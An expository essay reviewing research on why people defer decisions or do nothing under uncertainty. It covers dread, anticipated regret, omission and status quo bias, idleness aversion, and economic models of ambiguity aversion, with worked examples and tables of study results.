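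The lack of an overall effect is hard to interpret because the descriptions varied what people knew about both the disease and the vaccine. Not knowing a disease's long-term effects is a reason to get vaccinated, while not knowing a vaccine's side effects is a reason to refuse, so the two may have cancelled out.

### Settled facts and open futures

Perhaps it matters whether the unknown event has already happened. Alquist and Baumeister conclude that people who don't know a settled fact, such as the result of an exam they have already sat, hold back, save their energy and look for information. When the outcome is still open, people act because they may be able to influence it.

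Several experiments in their review fit the part about open futures:

- People bet more on a die before somebody rolls it than afterwards, when the result exists but they can't see it.
- People who would get an electric shock for a wrong guess preferred to guess before the roll. Without the shock, they had no preference.
- Five people each claimed points from a pool of between 250 and 750, without seeing one another's claims, and got nothing if they claimed too much between them. Those who claimed first asked for 139 on average, and those who claimed last asked for 102.
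- When people could earn $2 by drinking about a quart and a half of water in two minutes, 43% managed it. When a coin toss afterwards would decide whether they got $1 or $2, 70% did.

The odds are the same before and after the die is rolled, so a general fear of uncertainty can't explain the difference. People may feel that they have some influence over an event that hasn't happened yet, even a random one. But the first three experiments compare bold bets and claims with cautious ones, so they don't show whether people would have preferred to do nothing.

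The main experiments on settled facts are in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Alquist, Baumeister and colleagues, 2020). In two of them, the researchers told some students that they would give a speech later and others that they wouldn't. With a third group, the experimenter pretended not to have the list of speakers. Everyone then did an unrelated task, either solving anagrams or playing Operation, a board game in which players lift small pieces out of a patient without touching the sides.

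In the other experiment, students matched coloured squares to sums. Some saw in-between colours such as blue-green that didn't clearly match any of the answers. Afterwards they worked on a tracing puzzle that, unknown to them, had no solution.

The table compares the students who didn't know with students who knew they would have to speak or, in the last two rows, with students who had clear colours. The last column shows *d*, the difference between the group averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

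| Unknown | Measure | Didn't know | Knew | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech or not (46 people) | Errors in Operation | 21.9 | 15.1 | 0.98 |
| | Seconds taken | 229 | 214 | about 0.24 |
| Speech or not (89 people) | Anagrams attempted | 11.4 | 15.6 | 0.61 |
| | Anagrams solved | 9.7 | 12.2 | 0.35 |
| Which answer fits (50 people) | Attempts at the puzzle | 18.0 | 27.0 | 0.63 |
| | Minutes on the puzzle | 10.6 | 14.5 | 0.49 |

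Students who might have to give a speech did worse than students who definitely had to, which would be surprising if only bad news mattered. However, the difference was statistically significant on just one of the two measures in each experiment, and the uncertain group in the first experiment had only about 13 people. Alquist and colleagues pooled all three experiments and reported a correlation of 0.10, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.2, which is smaller than every figure in the table.

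In the anagram experiment, students who knew they would speak felt almost as uncertain (6.8 on a nine-point scale) as those who didn't know (7.2). The researchers looked for the psychological process behind the effect and didn't find it. They now suggest that uncertainty is a cue to save energy for whatever comes next.

These experiments measured how well and how long people worked, not whether they turned anything down. To connect them with choice, Alquist and Baumeister cite the 1992 two-step gamble, in which students decided whether to bet again without knowing how the first coin had landed. They treat the refusals as a primitive impulse to stop and save energy. But refusing an imaginary bet takes as much energy as accepting it. The second toss was also still in the future in every version, so under their theory people had a reason to act as well as a reason to hold back. When others repeated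 the gamble, the effect was mostly weaker or absent.

Their review also includes a counterexample, in which Hsee and Ruan left people in a room with joke pens, some of which gave an electric shock. People clicked the pens they weren't sure about more often than pens they knew were safe or knew would shock them. Here, not knowing a fact that was already settled made people more active. It may be that people avoid committing themselves while a fact is missing, but will readily do something that reveals it.

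### Dread and the wish to get it over with

Waiting for bad news is unpleasant, and people may act early to shorten the wait. Dawson and Johnson (2026), in *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences*, developed a model in which dread, the pain of imagining a future loss, makes people both cautious and impatient.

Suppose someone can toss a coin to win or lose $100, but will learn the result only after three months. Imagining an outcome gives her 5% of its value in pleasure or pain each month, and dread hurts twice as much as looking forward to a win feels good. For her, the gamble is worth:

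Winning and losing: 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 = 0

Looking forward to a win: 0.5 × 100 × 0.05 × 3 = 7.5

Dreading a loss: −2 × 0.5 × 100 × 0.05 × 3 = −15

Total: 0 + 7.5 − 15 = −7.5

She turns the gamble down, although she would be indifferent to it if she learned the result immediately. If she had to gamble, she would give up as much as $15 of the possible prize to toss the coin now and avoid the wait, because 0.5 × 85 − 0.5 × 100 is also −7.5. Dread therefore makes her avoid the gamble if possible, but also makes her want an unavoidable one settled sooner.

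Dawson and Johnson estimated the strength of dread using a long-running British survey that asked people each year whether they expected to be better or worse off financially in a year's time. It also measured their psychological well-being on a 36-point scale. Among 13,969 people, expecting to be worse off was associated with a 0.58-point drop in well-being, and expecting to be better off with a 0.09-point rise. Dread was about 6.2 times as strong as savouring, the pleasure of looking forward to a gain. For income changes that had already happened, losses mattered about twice as much as gains (1.06 against 0.52 points).

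The ratio of six is imprecise because savouring was so weak. The 95% confidence interval for savouring ran from 0.03 to 0.16 points, and dividing 0.58 by those limits gives ratios from about 4 to 22. People who expect to be worse off may also be thinking of bigger changes than people who expect to be better off, although the researchers adjusted for changes in circumstances such as work and family.

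People with a larger gap between dread and savouring were slightly less willing to take risks and slightly less patient. On a scale from 1 to 10, willingness to take risks was 5.1 for people two standard deviations above the average gap and 5.6 for people two standard deviations below it. Patience was 64 out of 100 for the first group and 68 for the second. The patience questions covered things like healthy eating and spending money wisely, so they don't show directly that these people want to hear bad news sooner.

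Dread can also lead people to avoid a decision that would start a wait. In a University of Bath summary of the research, Dawson gives the example of people who put off medical screening because they dread waiting for the result. Others would rather not hear the result at all. Howell and Sweeny describe an experiment in which women could learn their risk of a disease the researchers had invented. When a high risk would mean a cheek swab, 45% chose not to know, compared with 66% when it would mean a cervical swab.

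Dread doesn't explain the holiday problem well. The student has to wait two days for her exam result whether or not she books, and paying the $5 fee to postpone the decision doesn't bring the result any sooner. It only leaves the holiday unsettled as well. Someone who mainly wanted to get things over with would book the holiday or refuse it now.

### Anticipated regret

Riggs, Dewhurst and Anderson distinguish anticipatory emotions, which people feel now while they imagine an event, from anticipated emotions, which they expect to feel if it happens. Dread is an anticipatory emotion. Regret affects a decision when it is anticipated, for example when a gambler refuses a bet because she knows she would regret it if she lost.

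Researchers can test for an emotional reaction by changing what people will find out afterwards. In *Consequences of Regret Aversion* (1996), Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues let people choose between a safer and a riskier gamble that they found about equally attractive. Everyone would learn the result of their own gamble. Some people would also learn the result of the riskier gamble if they chose the safer one, and others would learn the result of the safer gamble if they chose the riskier one.

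People tended to choose the gamble whose result they were going to see anyway, because then they wouldn't find out what they had missed. Those who were going to see the riskier gamble's result therefore took more risks, and those who were going to see the safer one's took fewer. Fear of uncertainty doesn't predict this difference, because both groups were offered the same gambles.

Regret doesn't always make people cautious, and it makes them passive only if they expect to regret a bad action more than a missed opportunity. It also doesn't always make people avoid painful knowledge. In an experiment that Alquist and Baumeister describe, most people who had just gambled on a set of cards paid to see where the winning card had been, although this could only show them what they had missed. Most people who were asked for advice recommended not paying.

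Anticipated regret about how things turn out can't produce a true disjunction effect by itself. Suppose going to Hawaii is better for the student than staying home by 4 units if she has passed and by 2 if she has failed, after allowing for any regret. If she doesn't know her result and the odds are even, going is better by 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 units. Regret over outcomes is part of what each outcome is worth to her, so the sure-thing principle still applies.

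Regret can explain the effect only if not knowing creates some extra regret. For example, she might expect to blame herself for not waiting two days for the result, even if she would have gone whatever the result. That extra regret would have to exceed 3 units.

Anticipated regret also requires some imagination. *Anticipated Emotions as Guides to Choice* describes people simulating what life would be like under each outcome. If people usually did this for the holiday problem, many would notice that they wanted to go whatever the outcome. Regret therefore fits poorly with the idea that people fail to think through the outcomes, unless they imagine blaming themselves without working out what they would have chosen.

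### Which emotions predict waiting?

The emotions make different predictions about the holiday problem, especially if the student can also pay for her exam result today.

| Emotional account | Pay $5 to hold the offer? | Pay $5 to get the result today? |
|---|---|---|
| Fear that paralyses | No, she does nothing and the offer lapses | No |
| Holding back until a settled fact is known | Yes | Yes |
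| Dread of the wait | No, she settles the holiday now | Yes, unless she would rather not know |
| Regret at deciding too soon | Yes | Yes |

In 1992, most of the students who didn't know their result paid to hold the offer, and very few turned it down. This is evidence against both literal paralysis and a rush to decide. Yukalov and Sornette could plausibly reply that frightened people also pay to postpone decisions, but their theory would then need to predict when fear leads people to postpone and when it leads them to refuse.

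Tversky and Shafir let people pay to postpone the decision but didn't offer to sell them the result early. If researchers offered both at the same price, people who dread the wait should buy the early result, while people who only want to avoid committing too soon would be happy with either.

Changing the timing would distinguish between the other accounts. If the student had to decide about the holiday before sitting the exam, her result would still be open, and Alquist and Baumeister's theory predicts that she would be more willing to book. If she got her result only after the holiday, she could not wait for it before deciding, so she would have less reason to expect to blame herself for deciding too soon. Researchers could also ask people how anxious they feel before they choose, and give some of them something calming. If fear causes the reluctance, the most anxious people should show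 the largest effect, and calming them should shrink it.

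## When do people favour doing nothing, and when doing something?

People also hold back when they have all the information they need. If they simply prefer inaction, uncertainty may have little to do with the student's hesitation over the trip to Hawaii, and she should hesitate in many other situations too.

Anderson's review, *The psychology of doing nothing*, traces deferral and three other habits to shared causes such as expected regret and the difficulty of choosing:

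- Status quo bias leads a shopper to buy her usual orange juice without looking at the new brand beside it.
- Omission bias is a preference for harm that comes from not acting over equal or smaller harm that comes from acting.
- Inaction inertia leads someone who missed a 15% discount on a table to refuse it at 10% off, although she might have bought it at that price if she had never seen the first offer.

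Nothing is unknown to the person looking at the table, so inaction inertia at least doesn't depend on uncertainty.

Doing nothing often preserves the status quo, but not always. Han, Quadflieg and Ludwig (2023), in *Decision avoidance and post-decision regret*, give the example of a tenant on a fixed-term energy contract. When the term ends, the supplier moves her to a different plan unless she acts to keep her current terms. Avoiding a decision also differs from avoiding an action. Berens and Funke describe someone who can't decide between two gym courses, and someone who has registered for one but can't bring herself to go. The student who pays $5 to hold the holiday price resembles the first.

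### When acting could cause harm

The best-known evidence for omission bias comes from vaccination. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 young children. A vaccine would prevent the flu, but its side effects might kill some children. Participants marked the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Anyone who cared only about the child's chance of survival should accept any rate up to 9 in 10,000.

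The table shows the average limit in five of the versions that 20 people answered. In all five, the flu killed 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children.

| What participants read | Highest acceptable death rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 5.5 |
| Only 100 children in 10,000 can die from the flu, and no test can identify them | 5.5 |
| Only 100 children in 10,000 can die from the vaccine, and no test can identify them | 4.4 |
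| The same, with a body chemical named as the cause | 3.2 |
| The vaccine has no side effects but sometimes fails to prevent the flu | 7.1 |

The third and fourth versions come close to testing whether missing information in itself makes people hold back. Suppose the vaccine kills 5 children in 10,000, all of them among the 100 who are vulnerable. A vulnerable child then has a 5% chance of dying from it, and every other child has none. A parent who could find out which group her child was in would vaccinate in one case and refuse in the other, so the sure-thing principle doesn't apply, and a test would be worth waiting for if there were one. Since there isn't, she still has to choose between a risk of 5 in 10,000 with the vaccine and 10 in 10,000 without it, just as in the basic version.

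Ritov and Baron conclude that people have a sensible habit of finding out before they act, and follow it even when they can't find out. People became less willing to vaccinate a child when told that some children were vulnerable to the vaccine. This happened even when the researchers explained that the test for vulnerability had to be done at birth and hadn't existed when the child was born. Of another 30 people who answered similar questions, 18 became less willing to vaccinate and three became more willing. The researchers also looked for signs that people assumed their own child was vulnerable, but found none.

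This is good evidence that missing information can put people off acting, because the overall risks stayed the same. But the effect appeared only when the missing information was about harm from the vaccine. Not knowing which children could die from the flu made no consistent difference, although it left just as much unknown. A general dislike of acting under uncertainty would not explain this difference.

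The last row of the table suggests that omission bias explains only part of people's reluctance. A vaccine that sometimes fails can't hurt anyone, yet the average limit was still only about 7. This was about 2 short of 9, roughly half the shortfall in the basic version. Some people may have disliked the bother of vaccinating, or misunderstood the question.

People show a smaller bias in direct choices. In an earlier experiment that Ritov and Baron describe, a disease killed 20% of patients and its treatment killed 15%. In 13% of cases, people refused the treatment and said they didn't want to be responsible for deaths. When the researchers swapped the two figures, people chose the deadlier treatment in only 2% of cases.

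Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, pooled 21 samples and found an average omission bias of *g* = 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). (Hedges' *g* is the *d* used in the last section, corrected for small samples.) The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions, and they found some signs that studies without an effect had gone unpublished. FORRT's *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* lists a successful replication, with 313 people, of a 1991 experiment that also concerned judgments of morality and responsibility.

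People may condemn harmful acts more than harmful omissions without being much less willing to act themselves. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?*, a laboratory experiment on active and passive generosity, found no omission effect in people's choices. It also describes a study by DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban, in which people divided money and could let a selfish split go through by doing nothing. They chose this option more often when another person could punish them. Their inaction looks like a way to escape blame, and blame matters much less to a student deciding whether to book her own holiday.

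For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues posted 200 surveys to subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Later researchers cite the results as evidence that a bias towards inaction affects real decisions outside the laboratory. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute how researchers have interpreted the vaccination studies. A parent who doubts the official figures on side effects may refuse a vaccine without having any such bias.

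People seem to judge acting more favourably than not acting when acting can't hurt anyone. Sunderrajan and Albarracín (2021), in *Are Actions Better than Inactions?*, asked 465 people to imagine either flipping a switch or not flipping one, and to rate the behaviour from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive). Some read only this, while others also read that the behaviour would save or waste some electricity.

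| Result | Flipping the switch | Not flipping it |
|---|---|---|
| Not described | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Saves energy | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Wastes energy | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Participants rated action higher than inaction unless it led to waste. They rated wasteful action and wasteful inaction about equally, although the researchers had predicted a lower rating for the action. The preference for flipping an unexplained switch was larger in a later experiment with 990 people from a nationally representative sample (5.3 against 3.7).

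"Not flipping a switch" is an odd example of inaction, though, because it suggests a failure to do something, such as turn off a light. People might have rated "sitting quietly" higher. In another experiment, Sunderrajan and Albarracín offered 141 online workers a choice between selecting buttons and only checking whether a button was already selected. Just over three quarters picked the more active task, but they didn't enjoy it significantly more than the others enjoyed theirs.

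### When there is something to keep

In 1988, the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser gave people hypothetical choices, sometimes presenting one option as the existing arrangement. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of these choices with 311 online participants in one round and 316 in another.

In one problem, a highway safety commission divides its budget between safer cars and safer roads. Some participants chose between four splits, such as 70% for cars and 30% for roads. Others were told that one of those splits was the current budget, and chose whether to keep it or switch to one of the other three. The odds of choosing a given split were at least about 2.5 times as high when it was the current budget as when it was an alternative to the current budget. That would raise the share of people choosing an option from 25%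 to about 45%.

Xiao and colleagues also found the bias in choices of investments and college jobs. They found little sign of it for the colour of a new car, although the 1988 study had found it for every colour. They suggest that a buyer can change the colour just by telling the dealer and knows exactly what she will get, whereas a new job means moving house and might turn out badly. If so, uncertainty about the alternative is one reason people stick with what they have. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the bias was strongest for the highway budget, where participants had nothing of their own at risk.

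Keeping an arrangement that has worked for years can also be a good policy, because the alternatives are less proven and comparing them all takes time. Xiao and colleagues point out that this doesn't fully explain the experimental results, because the descriptions gave participants no more information about the current option than about the others.

Xiao and colleagues cite an example from outside the laboratory, a 1993 study of car insurance in two American states with different defaults. In Pennsylvania, drivers had the full right to sue unless they gave up part of it for a lower price, and 75% kept the full right. In New Jersey, drivers had to pay more to get the full right, and only 20% did.

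People may fail to act because they prefer the status quo or because they prefer doing nothing. Ritov and Baron report that they separated the two by asking people whether they would act to prevent a change, and they concluded that the preference for doing nothing mattered and the preference for the status quo didn't. Han and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about regret. They pooled 59 comparisons, from 13 papers, of how much people regretted a decision after making it, or thought somebody else would. Keeping the status quo was associated with less regret than changing it (*g* = −0.45), but failing to act wasn't reliably associated with less regret than acting (*g* = 0.11, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.43).

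Seven of the comparisons on failing to act came from a single paper, so that result may change as researchers add more. Most of the students in the holiday problem chose to defer. People may put off decisions to spare themselves regret, but Han and colleagues found no study of deferral that met their criteria, so there is no pooled evidence that deferring reduces regret.

### When people expect someone to act

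Regret is supposed to favour inaction because people blame themselves more for acting than for not acting. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky illustrated this in 1982 with a story that Sunderrajan (2019) retells in *The Value of Action*. George switches his shares to another company, and Paul decides against switching. Both lose the same amount of money, but most people think George feels worse, a pattern psychologists call the action effect.

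The effect also occurs with good results. In a version by the psychologist Janet Landman, George moves to a different section of a biology course and Paul stays where he is. Both get an A, and people expect George to feel better about it. If actions do intensify feelings, people will feel both good and bad results more strongly when they have acted, so someone who expects a good result has a reason to act.

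The action effect may be weaker than it looks. Ioannis Evangelidis and Manissa Gunadi ran seven experiments with stories about one character who acts and another who does not. According to Esade's *Do we really feel stronger emotions when we act?*, most people said the two characters would feel the same when that was one of the possible answers. In six of the seven experiments, only a minority thought action led to stronger feelings. *Do we regret group actions more than group inactions?* (2025) tested a political case, the deadlock in the US Congress over aid to Ukraine. Its three experiments gave mixed results separately and a small action effect when combined.

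The effect also depends on what people think is normal. Feldman and Albarracín (2017), in *Norm theory and the action-effect*, described groups in which most people acted or most people didn't. When inaction was usual, participants expected the person who acted to feel more regret than the person who didn't. When action was usual, the difference shrank or reversed. Ritov and Baron likewise mention an earlier study in which people in a position of responsibility leaned towards acting.

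Football goalkeepers are the standard example of people favouring action. Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues found in 2007 that goalkeepers facing a penalty almost always dived to one side, although they would have saved more kicks by staying in the middle. Goalkeepers have a strong incentive to choose well, but they must commit themselves before they know where the kick will go. Everyone expects them to dive, so one who stands still while the ball goes into the corner looks as if he didn't try, and will probably regret the goal more than if he had dived. Staying in the middle would work less well if goalkeepers did it regularly, because kickers would stop shooting there.

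A bad result last time can also turn inaction into the choice people regret. In Han and colleagues' data, how much regret went with the avoidant option depended heavily on what had happened before:

| Previous result | Comparisons | *g* |
|---|---|---|
| None, or neutral | 51 | −0.28 |
| Good | 4 | −1.04 |
| Bad | 4 | 1.40 |

A negative number means less regret after avoiding the decision. After a bad result, people who stuck with the same choice were judged, by themselves or others, to feel much more regret than those who changed. The last two rows rest on four comparisons each, all about keeping the status quo, but the difference between them is very large.

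Broekaert and colleagues' gamblers generally played more often after a loss than after a win, perhaps because a bad result also pushed them to act. The students in the 1992 study, by contrast, played more often after a win.

Uncertainty can itself prompt people to act. *Why uncertainty makes us change our behavior* (Medical Xpress, 2021) describes a study in which Adrian Walker and colleagues at UNSW Sydney had people sell pairs of chemicals to aliens in a computer game. Participants learned that one strategy reliably earned 15 points. Halfway through, 35 of them began to earn a random amount between 8 and 22 points from it, and they started trying other strategies, although the old one was still the best. For another 35, the range widened gradually, from 14–16 points to 13–17 and so on until it reached 8–22, and most of them kept to the old strategy.

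Both groups ended up facing the same uncertainty, so uncertainty alone didn't decide whether people kept to their old strategy. Trying another strategy after a sudden change is quite reasonable, because a player can't know that the others haven't improved. The experiment is evidence against a general attachment to the status quo under uncertainty. But even players who kept to the old strategy made a sale every round, so it doesn't show whether people would rather have stopped playing.

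### Rest, delay and refusal

People who choose to do nothing may simply want to rest. We can test this by removing the uncertainty and seeing whether they still choose to sit idle. Wu, Ferguson and Inzlicht (2023) did this in 12 studies, reported in *Do Humans Prefer Cognitive Effort Over Doing Nothing?* In each round, participants chose between a deck of cards that gave them a small mental task for about ten seconds and one that gave them nothing to do.

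| Task | Alternative | Share of choices for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Add 3 to each of four digits | Do nothing | 60%, 58% |
| Add 1, 2, 3 or 4 to each digit | Do nothing | 55% |
| Add 1 to each digit | Do nothing | 50%, 49%, 46% |
| Name the colour a word is printed in | Do nothing | 54% online, 40% in the laboratory |
| Name the colour a word is printed in | Watch a computer do it | 63%, 67% |
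| Count pictures | Look at the pictures | 59%, 51% |

People on the whole did not avoid effort when the alternative was doing nothing. They preferred adding 3 to doing nothing, but didn't prefer adding 1 to doing nothing. In a pilot study with 49 people, however, people chose adding 3 over adding 1 only 39% of the time. These results suggest that people were weighing boredom as well as effort, and that an easy sum does little to relieve boredom. Different people took part in each study, so the results don't show that any one person's preferences were circular.

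The preference for effort was small overall (*d* = 0.21) and disappeared under some rules for excluding participants. The researchers excluded 780 people who admitted doing something else during the study, such as looking at their phones. That is defensible, since someone reading messages isn't doing nothing, but it may also have removed people who would happily have skipped the tasks. The appeal of working also faded in the laboratory study, where participants chose the task half the time in the first 25 rounds but only 40% of the time over all 100.

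In 2010 Christopher Hsee and colleagues, who called the dislike of having nothing to do "idleness aversion", gave students a wait of about 15 minutes, which they could spend sitting still or walking to a more distant place and back. The students mostly stayed put when the walk had no point, but many walked when given even a trivial reason, such as a different kind of sweet at the other end. Those who walked felt better afterwards. This fits Shafir and colleagues' view that people look for a reason before they act, but it also shows that a weak reason can be enough when the alternative is boredom and acting risks nothing.

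A student deciding about Hawaii isn't choosing whether to rest, so results about idleness tell us little about her.

A shopper who puts off buying a table can still buy it later, but one who refuses it loses the chance. Berens and Funke found that when inaction means refusal, the choice depends mainly on how attractive the offer is. A missed discount can make an offer less attractive by comparison. Han and colleagues found only three comparisons that measured regret in cases of inaction inertia, where people who missed a better offer are less likely to accept a later one. All three pointed to more regret after people turned the second offer down. Refusing the table may therefore help the shopper avoid a reminder of the better price, but it may be a poor way to avoid regret.

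In the two-step gamble, refusing is final and playing risks a loss. Fewer people played when the first result was unknown, but in the 1992 study this drop disappeared when the player was certain to stay ahead. This fits Ritov and Baron's finding that missing information made people reluctant to act only if it concerned harm from acting.

Changing the default would show whether people prefer inaction itself, in the holiday problem as well as in the gamble. The student could start with a holiday already booked, and either cancel it today or pay $5 to be able to cancel later. If she wants to avoid deciding before she knows her result, she should pay the $5 here too. If she prefers doing nothing, she will keep the booking and go to Hawaii.

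## Can aversion to unknown probabilities explain inaction?

Someone may turn down an offer just because she doesn't know the odds, without fearing the offer or preferring inaction. Economists have worked out when not knowing the odds will make a person hold back, using models that start from the urns in Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*.

### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg described two urns, each containing 100 balls that are either red or black. One holds 50 of each colour, and the mix in the other is unknown. A player who draws the colour she bet on wins $100. With either urn, most of the people Ellsberg asked didn't mind which colour they bet on. But most preferred to draw from the 50–50 urn, whichever colour they bet on.

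No estimate of the unknown mix can explain why someone would prefer the 50–50 urn both for a bet on red and for a bet on black. If she prefers it for a bet on red, she seems to think that less than half the balls in the unknown urn are red. More than half must then be black, so she should prefer the unknown urn for a bet on black. The preference for the 50–50 urn weakened only a little when people had drawn a small sample from the unknown urn and got equal numbers of each colour.

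In a second problem, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People choose between the first two bets below, then between the last two.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people choose "red" and then "black or yellow", the two bets with known chances (30 in 90 and 60 in 90). These choices break Savage's axiom P2, because the bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow. They would make sense only if red were more likely than black in the first choice and less likely in the second.

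Ellsberg collected these answers under what he called "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", but most of Esponda and Vespa's participants also broke P2 in similar bets. Several decision theorists, including Savage, told Ellsberg that they wanted to keep their answers even after seeing that they conflicted with the axioms.

Ellsberg concluded that these people cared about ambiguity, which depends on how much information they have about the odds and how reliable and consistent it is. Avoiding the worst result can't explain their choices by itself, because the worst result of every bet was $0. But they had to bet on something, so testing whether ambiguity can stop people from acting requires adding the option of not betting.

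### Judging a bet by its worst odds

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; journal article 1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed that people who can't settle on one probability consider a set of them. A person works out the expected utility of each option under every probability in her set, then picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest, which is why economists call the rule "maxmin".

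Suppose she thinks the unknown urn has between 40% and 60% red balls. If we treat dollars as utility, a bet on either colour is worth at least $40, because she thinks at least 40% of the balls are that colour. Either bet on the 50–50 urn is worth $50, so she prefers that urn for both colours.

The theory rests on axioms, as Savage's does. One, which Gilboa and Schmeidler call uncertainty aversion, requires that someone who is indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, she could toss a fair coin to choose a colour to bet on in the unknown urn. If a share *r* of the balls is red, her chance of winning is 0.5 × *r* + 0.5 × (1 − *r*) = 0.5, whatever *r* is. The coin toss removes the ambiguity, so she values this mixture at $50.

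Now suppose she can take a bet that wins $200 or loses $100, and she thinks the chance of winning, *p*, is between 0.3 and 0.6. Its expected value is

200*p* − 100 × (1 − *p*) = 300*p* − 100,

which is −10 if *p* is 0.3 and 80 if *p* is 0.6. Not betting is worth 0, so she refuses. She also refuses the opposite bet, in which she wins $100 whenever the first bet would lose and loses $200 whenever it would win. That bet is worth 100 − 300*p*, which runs from 10 down to −80.

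Someone with a single estimate of *p* would take the first bet if her estimate was above one third and the opposite bet if it was below. If it was exactly one third, she would have no reason to take either.

In *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, Dow and Werlang (1992) applied this reasoning to investors. Taking the first bet is like paying $100 for an asset that will be worth $300 or nothing. Taking the opposite bet is like selling the asset short, which means receiving $100 now and owing whatever the asset turns out to be worth. The person in the example would buy only below $90 (0.3 × 300) and sell short only above $180 (0.6 × 300). Dow and Werlang show that an investor who is averse to ambiguity will do neither over a range of prices, whereas standard expected utility theory predicts only one such price.

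One approach uses probabilities that don't add up to one. For example, a person might give an asset a 0.3 chance of paying and a 0.4 chance of not paying, with the missing 0.3 reflecting her lack of confidence. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that this approach and the worst-case rule give the same results in an important class of cases.

Aversion to ambiguity seems to explain inaction in the example, where the person refuses to bet because not betting gives her a certain result. Such inaction could be common, since *Ambiguity and Asset Markets* (Epstein and Schneider, 2010) notes that investors are typically not told the odds. But if she already holds the first bet and can give it up for nothing, the same aversion makes her act. She compares a worst case of −10 with a certain 0 and gives up the bet. She would even pay up to $10 to get rid of it.

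### Leaving the status quo only for something clearly better

Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002) sets out a model in which she would keep the bet. He wrote the paper in 1986 and named the theory after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk from what economists now call ambiguity. Bewley also gives each person a set of probabilities, but the person prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. If the first option is better under some and worse under others, the person can't rank the two. Economists call such preferences incomplete.

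Bewley then assumes inertia, meaning that a person stays with the status quo unless she prefers the alternative. If she starts with nothing, she refuses both bets because each would lose money on average under some of the probabilities. If she starts with the first bet, she keeps it because giving it up would cost her $80 on average if *p* were 0.6. She would have to be paid more than $80 to give it up, although she would have accepted it for anything over $10.

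Bewley's model was partly meant to explain why people who disagree rarely bet with each other. If one person thinks the chance of rain is 60% and another thinks it is 40%, standard theory implies that both should welcome a bet at even odds. In the model, they bet only if the lowest probability one of them considers possible is higher than the highest the other considers possible.

Bewley claims that inertia is compatible with rationality, not that rationality requires it. Without the inertia assumption, a person's choice between options she can't rank would be arbitrary, and a series of such choices could return her to where she started with less money. Inertia prevents this because she moves only when the change is an improvement under every probability distribution she considers.

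In this theory, the status quo is whatever the person already planned to do, which may involve a lot of activity. Someone on her way to the airport when an ambiguous alternative comes up would still catch her flight. This differs from a reluctance to act, which would make her turn back.

The model also leaves many choices open. Someone who thinks the unknown urn has between 40% and 60% red balls can't rank it against the 50–50 urn, so Bewley admits that Ellsberg's results neither confirm nor contradict his theory. Gilboa and Schmeidler's model does explain those results. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* applies both models' rules to the same set of probabilities. An option is "objectively rational" if it is at least as good as the alternative under every probability, and "subjectively rational" if its worst case is at least as good as the alternative's.

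In *Status quo bias, multiple priors and uncertainty aversion*, Ortoleva (2010) assumed status quo bias as an axiom, under which an option that is at least as good as another becomes strictly better once it is the status quo. From this and more standard axioms, he derived Bewley's rule for leaving the status quo.

In one version of the model, a person has two sets of probabilities. She uses the larger set to decide whether to give up the status quo, and the smaller set, with the worst-case rule, when there is no status quo or when several alternatives beat it. Suppose the larger set runs from 0.3 to 0.6 and the smaller from 0.4 to 0.5. If she chooses between the first bet and nothing, with neither as the status quo, the bet's worst value is 300 × 0.4 − 100 = 20, so she takes it. If she starts with nothing, she also considers 0.3, at which the bet loses money on average, so she declines it.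 Ortoleva concludes that having a status quo makes people more averse to ambiguity.

The table compares the theories, with a person who is sure that *p* is 0.45 as the standard case.

| Situation | One probability (0.45) | Gilboa and Schmeidler | Bewley | Ortoleva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet or nothing, no status quo | Takes the bet | Takes nothing | Could choose either | Takes the bet |
| Starts with nothing, offered the bet | Takes it | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
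| Starts with nothing, offered the opposite bet | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Starts with the bet, can give it up free | Keeps it | Gives it up | Keeps it | Keeps it |

To tell the last three theories apart, an experimenter needs to give some people an ambiguous bet to start with, rather than only offering new bets.

### Do people hold on to ambiguous options?

*Ambiguity Seeking as a Result of the Status Quo Bias* (2006) reports three experiments in which people already had an ambiguous option and could exchange it for one with known odds. They preferred to keep what they had, with or without real incentives, and whether the experimenter or the participants had determined their starting option. Under the worst-case rule they should usually have swapped, much as the person in the example gives up her bet. Ortoleva cites the result as consistent with his model.

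Insurance provides another test. Suppose somebody faces a possible loss of $300 and everyone agrees that its chance lies between 0.3 and 0.6. Under the worst-case rule, she would pay up to $180 for full cover, and an insurer who follows the same rule would accept $180. In Bewley's model, she would pay no more than $90, because insurance has to be worthwhile even if the chance is only 0.3, while the insurer would still want at least $180. Bewley cites experiments by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth that tend to confirm this gap between buyers' and insurers' prices when the probability is vague. These results count against the worst-case rule, which predicts no gap when the buyer is the one facing the loss.

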